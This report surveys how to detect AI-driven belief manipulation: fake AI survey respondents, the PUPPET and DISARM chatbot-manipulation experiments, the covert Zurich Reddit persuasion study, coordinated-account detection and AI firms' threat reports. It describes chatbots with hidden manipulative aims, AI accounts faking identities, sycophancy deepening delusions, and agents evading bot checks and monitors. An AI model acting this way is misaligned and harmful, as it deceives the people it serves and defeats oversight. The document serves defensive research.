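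A monitor can check for a phantom swing by seeing whether the mix of past votes in the sample changed along with current opinions. If it did, weighting by past vote or party removes much of the error. Weighting is fairly safe in a panel, because the monitor can use answers people gave before the shift. In a fresh sample, some people may have changed party and opinion together, in which case weighting by current party would hide part of a real change.

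A covert campaign could also cause a phantom swing by discouraging one side's supporters, so that fewer of them answer polls. If they also became less likely to vote, the swing would predict a real change in the election result, even though nobody's preference had changed. Gelman and colleagues consider a link between poll response and turnout speculative. In 2012, Democrats had returned to their earlier response rate by the third debate.

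### Changes in the question or the classifier

Rewording a question can shift answers more than a campaign can. For example, far more Americans say the government spends too little on "assistance to the poor" than say so about "welfare". When a question changes, pollsters usually ask half the sample the old version and half the new one during the changeover, then subtract the difference from later readings. But with 500 people in each half, the margin of error on that difference is about 6 points, so the correction can create a false shift or hide a real one.

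Software that labels posts can cause the same problem. He and colleagues found that five AI models agreed with existing labels on Reddit posts 81% to 96% of the time. A model with a constant error rate makes real shifts look smaller. Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of the posts on each side, and the true share in favour rises from 50% to 60%. The measured share will rise only from 50% to 58%.

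A change in the error rate of the model that labels posts can look like a shift in opinion. Suppose that 80% of posts favour a policy and 20% oppose it. A model that labels both kinds correctly 81% of the time will label 69% of posts as in favour, while one that is correct 96% of the time will label 78% that way. A platform that replaced the first model with the second would see a jump of 9 points, although the posts had not changed. Relabelling the old posts with the new model would show that the change of model caused the jump. But a new slang term or a popular joke can also cause an unchanged model to mislabel posts, so people also need to check samples of posts from before and after any jump.

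### AI accounts counted as people

A count of posts or accounts can jump because AI accounts have arrived, even if they persuade nobody. In He and colleagues' simulation, 80 AI agents opposed to feminism persuaded almost nobody, and only one of the 200 simulated people ended up opposed. A monitor that weighted every account equally and could not distinguish agents from people would have counted 81 opponents among 280 accounts, or 29%.

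The alarm would have detected covert activity even though public opinion had not shifted. Investigators looking for a covert operation might find such a jump more useful than a real shift in opinion, because the data would include the accounts responsible. A monitor should therefore record whether a jump came from new accounts or from existing accounts that changed sides. It should count accounts as well as posts, since a few very active accounts can dominate a count of posts.

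### AI survey respondents

Online polls have a similar weakness. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers surveys while posing as a person with a consistent age, income and political party. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the questions that researchers use to catch careless respondents and simple bots. When Westwood instructed it to favour one party, it changed its answers about the president and the candidates but still reported its assigned party accurately. Weighting by party would therefore not correct for these answers, although it removes much of the false swing caused by changes in who responds.

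Westwood calculated how many such respondents could distort seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. The polls had about 1,600 respondents on average. Between 10 and 52 such respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead, and between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error.

A small number of fake respondents can also cause a false alarm. If 1,000 real respondents were evenly split and 97 fake ones were added who all gave the same answer, support for that answer would appear to rise from 50% to 54.4%. To produce the same rise by persuasion, a campaign would have to change millions of people's minds. A sudden shift that appears only in an open online poll is therefore more likely to come from a problem with the respondents than from a change in public opinion.

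Critics question whether such agents could get into real polls. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) point out that finishing one survey is much easier than remaining in a panel that tracks its members' identities, devices and past behaviour. They also object that Westwood did not release the code, so others cannot repeat the test. The journal that published Westwood's study rejected their reply, and one of the critics works for Prolific, which supplies survey participants. Westwood concedes that an attacker would need panel accounts and would have to be selected for the poll, and says that polls that sample from address lists are probably immune.

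Estimates of how many AI agents answer surveys vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study, funded by Prolific, that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of responses from a thirteenth platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were poor, while AI chatbots outperformed people on nearly all the study's quality measures, which suggests that the flagged answers came from old-fashioned bots. Westwood objected that nobody outside Prolific could test its detector.

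*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because the researchers first tried their detection tests on 211 people whom they watched in person. Only 2.4% of these people failed. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. Some of the failures could be from people who looked up or pasted in their answers.

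Zhang and colleagues also found that the suspect responses raised the average rating on a question about how ethical it was to use AI to complete surveys. The average was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. When the researchers removed the suspect responses, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The tests caught every agent built by experts who did not know what the tests were. One agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but it cost $6.23 per survey, while participants earned $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could profit this way, but an influence operation doesn't need to profit. At that price, 97 fake responses would cost about $600, plus the cost of getting the accounts into the panel.

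AI agents that can answer surveys are also getting cheaper. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, found that free agents running on a user's own computer performed about as well as commercial ones. No single check reliably caught all of them, though answers in the respondent's own words distinguished agents from people best. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, suggest looking at the whole sample instead. AI agents are often near-copies of one another, so if answers become more alike, agents may be present even though each response looks normal. A monitor could track the variety of answers as well as their average.

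Survey participants who use AI to write their answers are a separate problem. If many of them use the same chatbot, an update to it could shift their answers overnight. About 9% of the 928 participants in three Prolific studies gave responses consistent with AI assistance or other outside help, according to a paper in *Advances in Methods and Practices in Psychological Science*.

Human fraud may still produce more bad survey data than AI does. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, Leib Litman, a co-founder of the survey company CloudResearch, describes video interviews with suspected bots who turned out to be people abroad answering surveys for money. A constant rate of fraud mostly distorts the measured level of opinion, but a sudden influx of such respondents would look like a shift in opinion.

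*Public opinion trends in American society*, which discusses the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, reports that face-to-face interviews almost eliminate the risk of AI respondents. But they are slow and expensive, and the General Social Survey normally takes place only every year or two. A monitor that needs weekly readings will usually have to rely on online panels or social media posts, where fake respondents and accounts are hardest to exclude. It could use those sources to detect a possible shift, then commission a smaller survey of people sampled from a list of addresses to check it. A survey of 1,000 people could confirm a jump of 10 percentage points if there were an equally reliable earlier survey to compare it with, but it would probably miss a jump of 2.

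## Tracking belief shifts in individual conversations and posts

A company that runs a chatbot can look for belief shifts without a national poll, because it has the text of every conversation and could also ask its users what they think. A social media platform has a similar record for people who post repeatedly about the same subject.

### Ratings before and after a conversation

The most direct method is to ask a person to rate a belief from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, then subtract. The direction of the change matters as well as its size. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* sorts the possible outcomes into five categories. People can switch to the AI's side, become more certain of a view the AI shares, become less certain of a view it disputes, stay the same, or move away from the AI's position. A monitor that recorded only size could not distinguish a 20-point move away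 from a chatbot's position from a 20-point move toward it.

Chatbot companies will rarely have such ratings. They would need to know in advance which belief to ask about, and the question might make users wary. They can instead infer the shift from the transcript.

### The PUPPET experiment

*The Hidden Puppet Master*, published in March 2026, tested how well this works on PUPPET, a dataset of conversations between OpenAI's GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each person chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement, such as that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high. They exchanged 5 to 10 rounds of messages with the chatbot and then rated the statement again.

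The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of six versions of the chatbot. Four had a hidden aim and a list of manipulative tactics. Two of these had a harmful aim, such as making a lonely user dependent on the chatbot, and two had a beneficial aim, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The remaining two versions gave neutral advice. Only one version in each pair used the participant's personal profile.

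Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points in either direction. That figure includes the neutral conversations, and some of it is noise. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and a reliability of 0.7, two ratings from people who have not changed their minds will differ by about 15 points on average. The noise was probably smaller here because participants could remember their first rating, but measuring it would require a control group that had no conversation.

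The direction of the change was a better sign of the chatbot's aim. The odds of moving toward the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful aim. This is still modest evidence about any one person, because if 40% of people would have moved that way anyway, doubling the odds raises the share to 57%.

The researchers then checked whether manipulative language predicted the size of the shift. GPT-4o scored every conversation on nine measures taken from earlier work on detecting manipulation and persuasion. Eight of the measures had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the shift, too small to distinguish from zero. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.14.

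Poor detection may explain part of this result. When two trained annotators labelled the tactics in 98 of the chatbot's messages, they chose the same label only 55% of the time. If a detector often mislabels tactics, its labels would correlate only weakly with belief shifts even if the tactics worked. The chatbot recorded which tactic it had chosen for each message, and comparing those records with the belief shifts would be a cleaner test.

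### Predicting the shift from the transcript

In the second half of the study, four language models read each transcript and the person's first rating, then predicted the second rating. The correlations between predicted and actual shifts ranged from 0.38 to 0.46, far higher than for the manipulation scores. The models' average errors are less impressive when compared with guessing that nobody changed their mind. That guess would be off by 15.7 points on average, which is the average size of the shifts.

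| Prediction method | Correlation with actual shift | Average error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |
| Guessing no change for everyone | None | 15.7 |

Of the four models, only GPT-4o clearly did better than a guess of "no change". Many participants' beliefs hardly changed, so that guess was nearly right for them, while the models often predicted a shift that did not happen. On a measure that penalises large errors more heavily, all four models did slightly better than the guess.

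A monitor would also usually lack the first rating, and that rating helps the prediction by limiting how far a person can move. However, all four models are old, and current ones may analyze conversations better.

GPT-4o's predictions were most accurate, with a correlation of 0.54, when the chatbot had a harmful aim and used the person's profile. All four models did worst, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34, when the chatbot used the profile but had a beneficial aim. *The Hidden Puppet Master* suggests that shifts are easier to predict when the persuasion is more overt. If so, this kind of monitor would be least reliable against a subtle manipulator.

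### Monitoring tactics or monitoring shifts

A monitor that looks for tactics examines what the chatbot wrote. It can catch an attempt that changed nobody's mind, and it needs no information about the user's beliefs. But it would miss a chatbot that steered people with carefully selected facts, and it would not show which users had been affected. A monitor that looks for belief shifts can detect the effect of any method, but it will also flag people who were persuaded by a good argument.

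The two monitors would mostly flag different conversations. If each flagged 10% of conversations and the flags were unrelated, as the PUPPET correlations suggest, only 1% of conversations would trigger both. A company that acted only on conversations that both flagged would ignore nearly all the conversations that either one flagged.

It may work better to ask whether the chatbot was pushing the user toward something. The annotators agreed much more closely on this than on which tactic a message used (0.80 versus 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a small sample, human raters scored how strongly the chatbot pursued a hidden aim, giving the manipulative versions an average of 4.5 out of 5 and the neutral ones 1.4. An AI judge separated them less clearly, with averages of 2.2 and 1.2.

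A company that hosts a chatbot for other businesses can also read the instructions those businesses gave the chatbot. An instruction to change users' beliefs is far stronger evidence of manipulation than a user's change of mind. Reading the instructions would not reveal an aim the model acquired in training.

### Telling users about the tactics

Smith and colleagues tested what happens when users receive this information during the conversation. Their interface, DISARM, appeared after the chatbot's third reply. It warned that the chatbot could be manipulative, then tagged messages that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Users could open a message to see the wording highlighted and the hidden aim explained. All participants talked to the same manipulative chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

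People without the interface moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim, and people with it moved 3.3. Both averages are probably inflated by chance, because the system offered each participant the topics on which their first ratings of belief and confidence were lowest, and unusually low answers tend to be followed by higher ones. The inflation affects both groups equally, so the 12-point difference between them is more reliable than either average.

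Individual shifts varied widely in both groups, with standard deviations of 25 and 22.6 points. If the shifts followed a bell curve, 35% of the people without the interface and 17% of those with it moved at least 25 points toward the chatbot's aim. An alarm set at 25 points would therefore still have flagged one in six people with the interface, even though the warnings removed most of the average effect.

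Another possible signal is how much users resist in their own messages. Among people who saw the warnings, 40.5% of messages continued the conversation without resistance, 28.4% disputed the chatbot's claims, and 4.6% challenged its motives. People who resisted less tended to move further toward the chatbot's aim, with a correlation of 0.28. But people getting good advice also have little reason to push back.

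The interface worked partly because it displayed the tactic the chatbot had planned before writing each message, so it did not have to detect anything. Smith and colleagues first tried having a language model identify the tactics from the text, but its labels matched those of two human annotators barely more often than chance. A commercial version would need a much better detector. The experiment also included no honest chatbot, so it does not show how often false warnings would lead people to reject sound advice.

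### Stance histories across posts

On social media, a monitor can label each of a person's posts on a topic by stance and look for changes over time. *Investigating User Radicalization* (Sakketou, Lahnala et al., 2022) introduced SPINOS, a dataset for studying such changes. It contains 3,526 Reddit posts by 638 users on eight subjects, including abortion, guns and nuclear energy. At least three people labelled each post as strongly or weakly for or against its subject, or as having no clear stance.

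The histories are short, with about 5.5 posts per user, typically spread over six months, and most posts take no clear stance. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026), which uses four of the topics, counts about 3.4 posts with a stance per user, yet cites long histories as a strength of the data. Few people could be followed for longer. On a Reddit forum about Brexit, *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) found that over 70% of active users appeared in only one of 27 time periods, and fewer than 1% stayed active for three in a row. A monitor that needed longer histories would mostly see the opinions of a small and unusually committed group.

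Sakketou and colleagues found that most users whose stance varied went back and forth instead of switching once. One user's posts on abortion were labelled, in order, strongly against, weakly for, weakly against, weakly for and weakly against. The posts in favour were about pregnancies that endanger the woman's life. This user may have opposed abortion except in medical emergencies the whole time, even though the labels switched between for and against four times.

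Labelling errors can make users seem to switch sides when they haven't. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 90% of posts as for or against, and a user who never changes their mind posts four times. The chance that all four labels agree is 0.9⁴ + 0.1⁴, or 66%, so about a third of such users would seem to switch sides at least once. *#Brexit* (2020) found that the labelled stance of 42% of Twitter users changed at least once over three periods of the Brexit debate. But the annotators agreed with one another less as the debate went on, so some of these changes may have been labelling errors caused by less explicit posts.

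Stances also change in predictable ways within a conversation. *TruthStance* (2026) followed Truth Social users who commented at least five times in one discussion. Those who began in favour of the original post often became neutral, while those who began against it usually remained opposed. A monitor with a baseline of no change would flag this ordinary shift towards neutrality as a sign of influence.

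Cost limits the quality of the labels too. *Modeling the Impact of Group Interactions on Climate-related Opinion Change in Reddit* (2025) checked two OpenAI models against SPINOS and used the less accurate one because it was cheaper. It treats any two consecutive posts with different labels as a change of opinion, so the abortion example would count as a change after the first post.

### AI accounts on r/changemyview

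Members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has nearly 4 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They publicly record their changes of mind by awarding a "delta" to a reply that convinces them to reconsider. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on the forum to see how many deltas the accounts could earn.

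The researchers' summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply. Some were based only on the post. Others also used the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from earlier posts. The rest came from a model trained on past comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 drafts and a model picked the best one.

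The replies that used personal details won deltas 18% of the time, those based only on the post 17%, and those from the specially trained model 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. The personal details added little or nothing. The comparison with people favors the AI, since the human rate includes careless replies while each AI reply was the best of 16. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts because they had since been deleted. If posters who changed their minds were less likely to delete their posts, the AI's rates are too high.

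A delta does not measure how much someone's view changed or whether the change lasted. In a discussion the summary uses as an example, someone awards a delta just for being made to consider factors they had ignored, which is a smaller change than giving up an opinion.

The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed a personal identity or experience. Posters who awarded deltas may have been responding partly to invented experiences.

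The experiment came to light because the researchers told the forum's moderators about it on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told members on 26 April. Ho (2025) reports that the researchers described contacting the moderators as a planned "disclosure step". They also said that no user had suggested that AI might have written the comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief lawyer said the company had not known about the experiment until it was over.

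Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* reports that automated spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, hiding their posts from other people without telling the account owners. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* raises the question of why, if Reddit could detect the accounts, it banned them only after the moderators complained. The reason may be that a spam filter blocks accounts without anyone investigating who runs them.

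The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives totals of 1,783 comments and 137 deltas, or about one delta a day. These visible changes of mind do not seem to have raised any alarm, perhaps because one a day would not stand out in a forum where people come to have their minds changed.

The individual AI accounts did not stand out much either, averaging about 52 comments and 4 deltas each. At the human rate, someone with 52 comments would earn between one and two deltas on average. About 6% of such people would earn at least four by luck, and skilled debaters would do so more easily. Ranking accounts by deltas might have put some of the AI accounts near the top, but among many successful people. Checking whether several of those accounts behaved alike would have revealed more than counting their deltas.

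### Delusions and long conversations

Smith and colleagues list psychosis associated with AI use among the most severe possible harms of manipulation. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that often involves delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly despite clear evidence against them. Neither the experiment by Smith and colleagues nor PUPPET can show whether delusions take hold abruptly or gradually, because the conversations lasted at most ten rounds and participants gave their final ratings immediately afterward. The PUPPET researchers also avoided high-stakes subjects.

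There is reason to expect some belief shifts to be gradual. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that small manipulative cues can build up over repeated exchanges, and that the context of a conversation can make a chatbot more sycophantic, meaning readier to flatter and agree. Jaidka and Ahmed cite evidence that chatbots endorse users' actions much more often than people do, and that this makes users surer they are right. A user could therefore become slightly more certain of a mistaken idea in each conversation, even if no single reply changed their mind.

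An alarm that compared belief ratings before and after each conversation would miss a delusion that builds slowly over many conversations, just as a week-by-week comparison of polls misses a slow drift. A cumulative record would catch it, but only if the company was already tracking that belief. Delusions can be about almost anything, so a fixed list of questions would probably not include the right one. Searching long transcripts for the user's growing certainty and the chatbot's repeated agreement seems more practical.

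Such a case might not count as AI manipulation. A chatbot that agrees too readily may have no hidden aim beyond keeping the user satisfied, although Smith and colleagues warn that rewarding agreeable answers in training can itself steer people. The distinction matters less to the company than to an investigator looking for a covert campaign, because the user may need help either way.

### The privacy cost

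A record of how someone's beliefs respond to arguments would be useful to a manipulator. Sakketou and colleagues warn that analysing opinion changes can identify people who are easily swayed. A monitor that protected users by finding those whose beliefs had moved furthest would also produce a list of such people.

The Zurich experiment shows how easily public posts can serve the same purpose. The system read up to 100 of a person's earlier posts and comments to guess their personal details. According to 404 Media, the model's instructions included the false claim that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

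Good monitoring also requires keeping sensitive data for longer. A company would need to measure someone's answer at least three times to separate a lasting change from a temporary one, which means storing political, medical or religious opinions for weeks and linking them to the same person. Removing names only partly protects people, because anyone can search for the exact wording of a public post. The SPINOS researchers separated posts from usernames and altered the wording of the examples they printed.

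The PUPPET results suggest that a monitor could do without personal profiles and lose little accuracy. Adding a participant's demographics and personality scores left the predictions of three of the four models almost unchanged, and raised DeepSeek's correlation only from 0.38 to 0.42. A monitor could also calculate shifts on the user's own device and report only the total number of large shifts on each topic. The company would then not know which users had changed their beliefs, and it would have to ask for volunteers to find out why the shifts happened.

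## Evidence that can confirm or refute an alarm

An alarm based on belief shifts does not identify who caused them. Investigators of covert influence operations usually start by finding suspicious accounts, websites or messages, then work out who runs them. They rarely measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. They mainly look for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts act together while misrepresenting who runs them. After an alarm, their methods can show whether a covert campaign was active on the topic, when it started and how many people it could have reached.

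Opinion polls supply none of the three kinds of evidence described in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, a guide to identifying who is behind a campaign. Technical evidence comes from digital infrastructure, such as the servers behind a website. Behavioural evidence is what the accounts do, such as posting the same material on several platforms. Contextual evidence includes the stories the accounts spread.

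### Accounts that behave too much alike

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out a general method for finding coordinated accounts. It needs no examples of known fakes. It assumes that people who act independently will rarely behave in nearly identical ways, and it has five main steps:

1. Choose a trace, meaning a kind of behaviour that independent users would be unlikely to share. It could be the links or images they post, their hashtags or the times at which they post. Leave out accounts with too little activity to compare.
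2. Link each account to the items it posted, and give popular items less weight.
3. Score every pair of accounts by how similar their items are.
4. Discard the weak connections.
5. Group the accounts that are still connected into clusters, and have people inspect them.

Pacheco and colleagues applied these steps to tweets about the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, using images as the trace. They compared the colours in each image, so that a cropped or brightened copy would still match the original, and excluded accounts that had tweeted fewer than five images. The similarity of two accounts was the number of images both had posted, divided by the number that either had posted. If one account posted 10 images and another posted 12, with 8 in common, the score would be 8/14, or 0.57. Keeping the strongest 1% of connections left three clusters containing 315 of the 2,945 accounts.

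The weighting in step 2 matters most for material that spreads widely. A common formula gives each item a weight of ln(N/n), where N is the number of accounts and n is the number that shared the item. Among 10,000 accounts, a tweet that 5,000 of them retweeted has a weight of 0.7, and one that only five retweeted has a weight of 7.6. Two accounts that both retweet the obscure tweet therefore look much more suspicious than two that retweet the popular one.

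A trace that few honest users would leave can make the filtering in step 4 unnecessary. One example is the repeated reuse of account names on Twitter, where an account could take a name that another had given up. Pacheco and colleagues found 23 accounts that had taken the same name within five days. They suspect that someone was trying to keep using a persona after people had reported it for abuse. Another six accounts passed seven names among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seemed to be raising money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents.

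### Fans, activists and coincidences

The method detects coordination, which is not always deceptive. In the Hong Kong data, one cluster supported the protests and two opposed them. Pacheco and colleagues examined data on the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation that Russian disinformation targeted during the Syrian civil war. They found one group that retweeted attacks on the organisation and another that retweeted messages supporting it. The method did not show which groups, if any, were hiding who ran them.

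In a study of the 2018 US midterm elections, Pacheco and colleagues looked for accounts that posted the same sequence of five or more hashtags on the same day. The largest cluster on 22 October had 404 accounts, all of which had tweeted through an app called Backfire Trump. The app sent President Trump a message calling for stricter gun control whenever someone died from gun violence. Its users had apparently let it post for them as part of an ordinary protest, so although the accounts were coordinated, an alarm that treated them as a covert campaign would have been a false positive. One of the smallest clusters was a pair of accounts promoting a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group.

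Even people who never communicate can look coordinated. Readers who press the share button on a news site all post the same words. Fans of a singer may share each new video within minutes of its release, and supporters of a cause may all repost the same few leaders.

The filter in step 4 also leaves something to investigate even if no campaign exists, because it always keeps the strongest 1% of connections. Pacheco and colleagues suggest a stricter test for future work. A researcher would randomly reassign the posted items among the accounts many times, recalculate the similarities each time, and keep only the real connections that the random reassignments almost never produced. The threshold would have to be very strict, because 2,945 accounts form about 4.3 million pairs. A coincidence with odds of one in 10,000 per pair would occur about 430 times. Even then, the test would rule out only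 chance, and the fans' connections would remain because they come from responding to the same video.

Paid astroturfing campaigns, which pose as grassroots movements, tend to leave some marks that real movements do not. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* compares campaigns on several continents and finds very similar patterns in all of them. Its explanation is that the people who run the accounts do not care about the cause, so they put little effort into inventing distinct personas or varying their behaviour between accounts, and their employers have limited means to make them try harder.

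A single cluster can contain both covert accounts and sincere ones. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) cites earlier research on sincere activists who became "unwitting agents" of state operations by passing on the operations' material. Finding a covert network inside a movement therefore doesn't show that the movement is fake.

Pacheco and colleagues measured precision, the share of alarms that are correct, by checking flagged accounts by hand. Precision was high in the White Helmets data but low in a search for cryptocurrency fraud, which flagged accounts for posting within the same half-hour, because many of those accounts were posting about something else. These checks counted a flag as correct if the accounts were coordinated. Precision would be lower for an alarm meant to find only covert influence, because flagging the gun control protesters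 would then be an error.

The cryptocurrency search also shows how hard it is to prove an effect. In one week of December 2017, the prices of three coins jumped after bursts of synchronised tweets, but the tweets were commenting on prices that were already moving. They may have pushed the prices up, followed them, or both. An investigator who finds a covert network posting about a topic on which opinion has just shifted faces the same question, and should first check whether the posts began before the shift.

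### How often bot detectors are wrong

Many researchers have looked for automated accounts one at a time instead of comparing accounts with one another. Their most popular tool was Botometer, which scores a Twitter account from 0 (probably human) to 1 (probably a bot). In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) scored 4,134 accounts every day for three months. They deliberately made the test easy by including many members of the US Congress and the German parliament among the humans, and many accounts that openly described themselves as bots among the bots. The remaining accounts came from a dataset that Botometer's developers had used to train it.

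A randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human 85% of the time, compared with 94% in the makers' own tests. Because most Twitter accounts belong to people, even a small error rate produces many false flags. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser assumed that 15% of accounts were bots and applied a threshold of 0.76, which an earlier study had used. The table shows their results as numbers of accounts in a population of 85,000 humans and 15,000 bots.

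| Test accounts | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Bots missed | Share of flagged accounts that were human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,000 | 2,100 | 12,000 | 41% |
| German politicians and self-declared bots | 1,500 | 4,750 | 13,500 | 76% |

In the first row, Botometer flagged only about 2.5% of the humans, yet those it flagged made up two-fifths of all flagged accounts. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked 27 politicians it had flagged, they found signs of automation in one, who had set her Facebook posts to also appear on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts.

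The scores also changed from day to day. Over three months, 27% of the self-declared bots and 7% of the German politicians were above the threshold on some days and below it on others. A count of bots based on these scores could therefore rise or fall even if the accounts in a debate stayed the same.

A clean result from a bot detector that misses most bots is weak evidence against a campaign. If the detector catches 20% of bots and its errors are independent, it will miss every bot in a network of ten 11% of the time. If it catches 10%, the chance is 35%. But bots in one network resemble each other, so the errors are probably not independent, and the detector might well miss all of them.

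Rauchfleisch and Kaiser note that a later version of Botometer performed better overall but still had too little training data in other languages. Desai and colleagues found that newer tools for recognising AI writing produce far fewer false positives on long documents, but posts are short. Even a perfect bot detector would miss campaigns run by people. In two of the three datasets where Pacheco and colleagues could check bot scores, most coordinated accounts had scores typical of humans.

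Investigators can sometimes test a claim about bots by checking whether online activity changed after an event that should have disrupted them. After strikes on data centres of the Russian technology company Yandex, viral posts claimed that Russian bots supporting the AfD in Germany, Reform UK and Donald Trump's MAGA movement had fallen silent. If those movements' online support had depended on bots running in the data centres, activity should have dropped. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* reports no notable decline. This refutes the viral claim but doesn't rule out all Russian activity, because bots running elsewhere would have been unaffected.

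### Campaigns written by AI

A detector that is unreliable on a single short post can be useful when a monitor combines its results across many posts. Grimme (2026) used this idea in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* to look for micro-campaigns, which are small bursts of coordinated AI-written posts. The method estimates whether each message is AI-written, then combines the estimates by time, user and topic to find clusters of suspicious messages.

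Suppose a detector flags 5% of human posts and 40% of AI posts. A single flag means little, but the number of flags across many posts is more informative. If humans wrote all 100 posts on a topic in one day, the detector would flag about 5 on average, and it would flag at least 15 on fewer than one day in a thousand. If AI accounts wrote 30 of the 100 posts, it would flag 15.5 on average.

This works only if the detector can tell AI posts from human ones at least somewhat. The detector in *CrisisFake* flagged both at nearly the same rate, so 30 AI posts among the 100 would add less than one flag on average. False flags on human posts also have to be spread evenly across writers. If a detector tends to mistake formal English for AI writing, a forum full of people who write formally could look like a campaign.

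Grimme tested the method by generating messages with GPT and inserting them into real streams of posts. A detector built on RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, performed best of those compared. The combined method recovered clear patterns in simulated campaigns. Grimme then applied it to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found coordinated activity across users, periods and new topics, as well as a growing amount of AI-written content.

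The simulated campaigns are the stronger test, because Grimme knew which messages were artificial, whereas nobody knew this for the election data. Some of the growth may have come from ordinary people who began using chatbots to write their posts. The detector might also do worse on messages from models that weren't used to produce its test messages.

AI campaigns also contain mistakes that can be found without statistical methods. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examines a collection of AI-written propaganda for repeated wording and for leaked instructions, meaning parts of the operator's request to the model that end up in the published text. A leak can be better evidence than any detector score because it shows that a machine wrote the text and may also reveal what the operator wanted readers to believe. That goal is directly relevant to whether the influence was manipulative, which is the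 hardest of the four inferences to draw from belief data.

### What an AI company can see

The company that provides a model has evidence that outside researchers lack, including what the operators of an influence campaign asked the model to do. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, asked mostly for comments in English, and told it to remove any sign that the writer was Russian. They used VPNs, which disguise a user's location, because OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia. One operator made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at five countries and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the channels' activity.

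OpenAI then looked beyond its own records, finding the posts on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram and examining the institute's website. Of 36 articles it checked, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", which suggests machine translation, because "svetofor" means traffic light in Russian and other Slavic languages. A few real people in Israel had apparently represented the institute, but OpenAI could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

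Account records can also correct an exaggerated view of what AI did. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* describes an influence operation as using ChatGPT to build a credible-looking institute. According to OpenAI, however, its models produced social media posts and logos, but none of the website's articles or country reports.

Operators sometimes reveal their whole way of working through their use of AI models. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several social media platforms automatically, and had it polish reports on their own work. DiResta mentions Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence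 campaigns. Documents like these show intent, which an investigator could otherwise only infer from the posts.

Most requests are less revealing. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context, such as translating a text, changing code or building a website. Leads from other companies can supply the context. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a tip from WhatsApp, though it concerned fraud in Cambodia rather than political influence. A belief alarm could provide a similar lead by indicating which topic a company should search for in its records. The company would still find nothing if the operators ran a downloadable model on their own computers or used a competitor's service.

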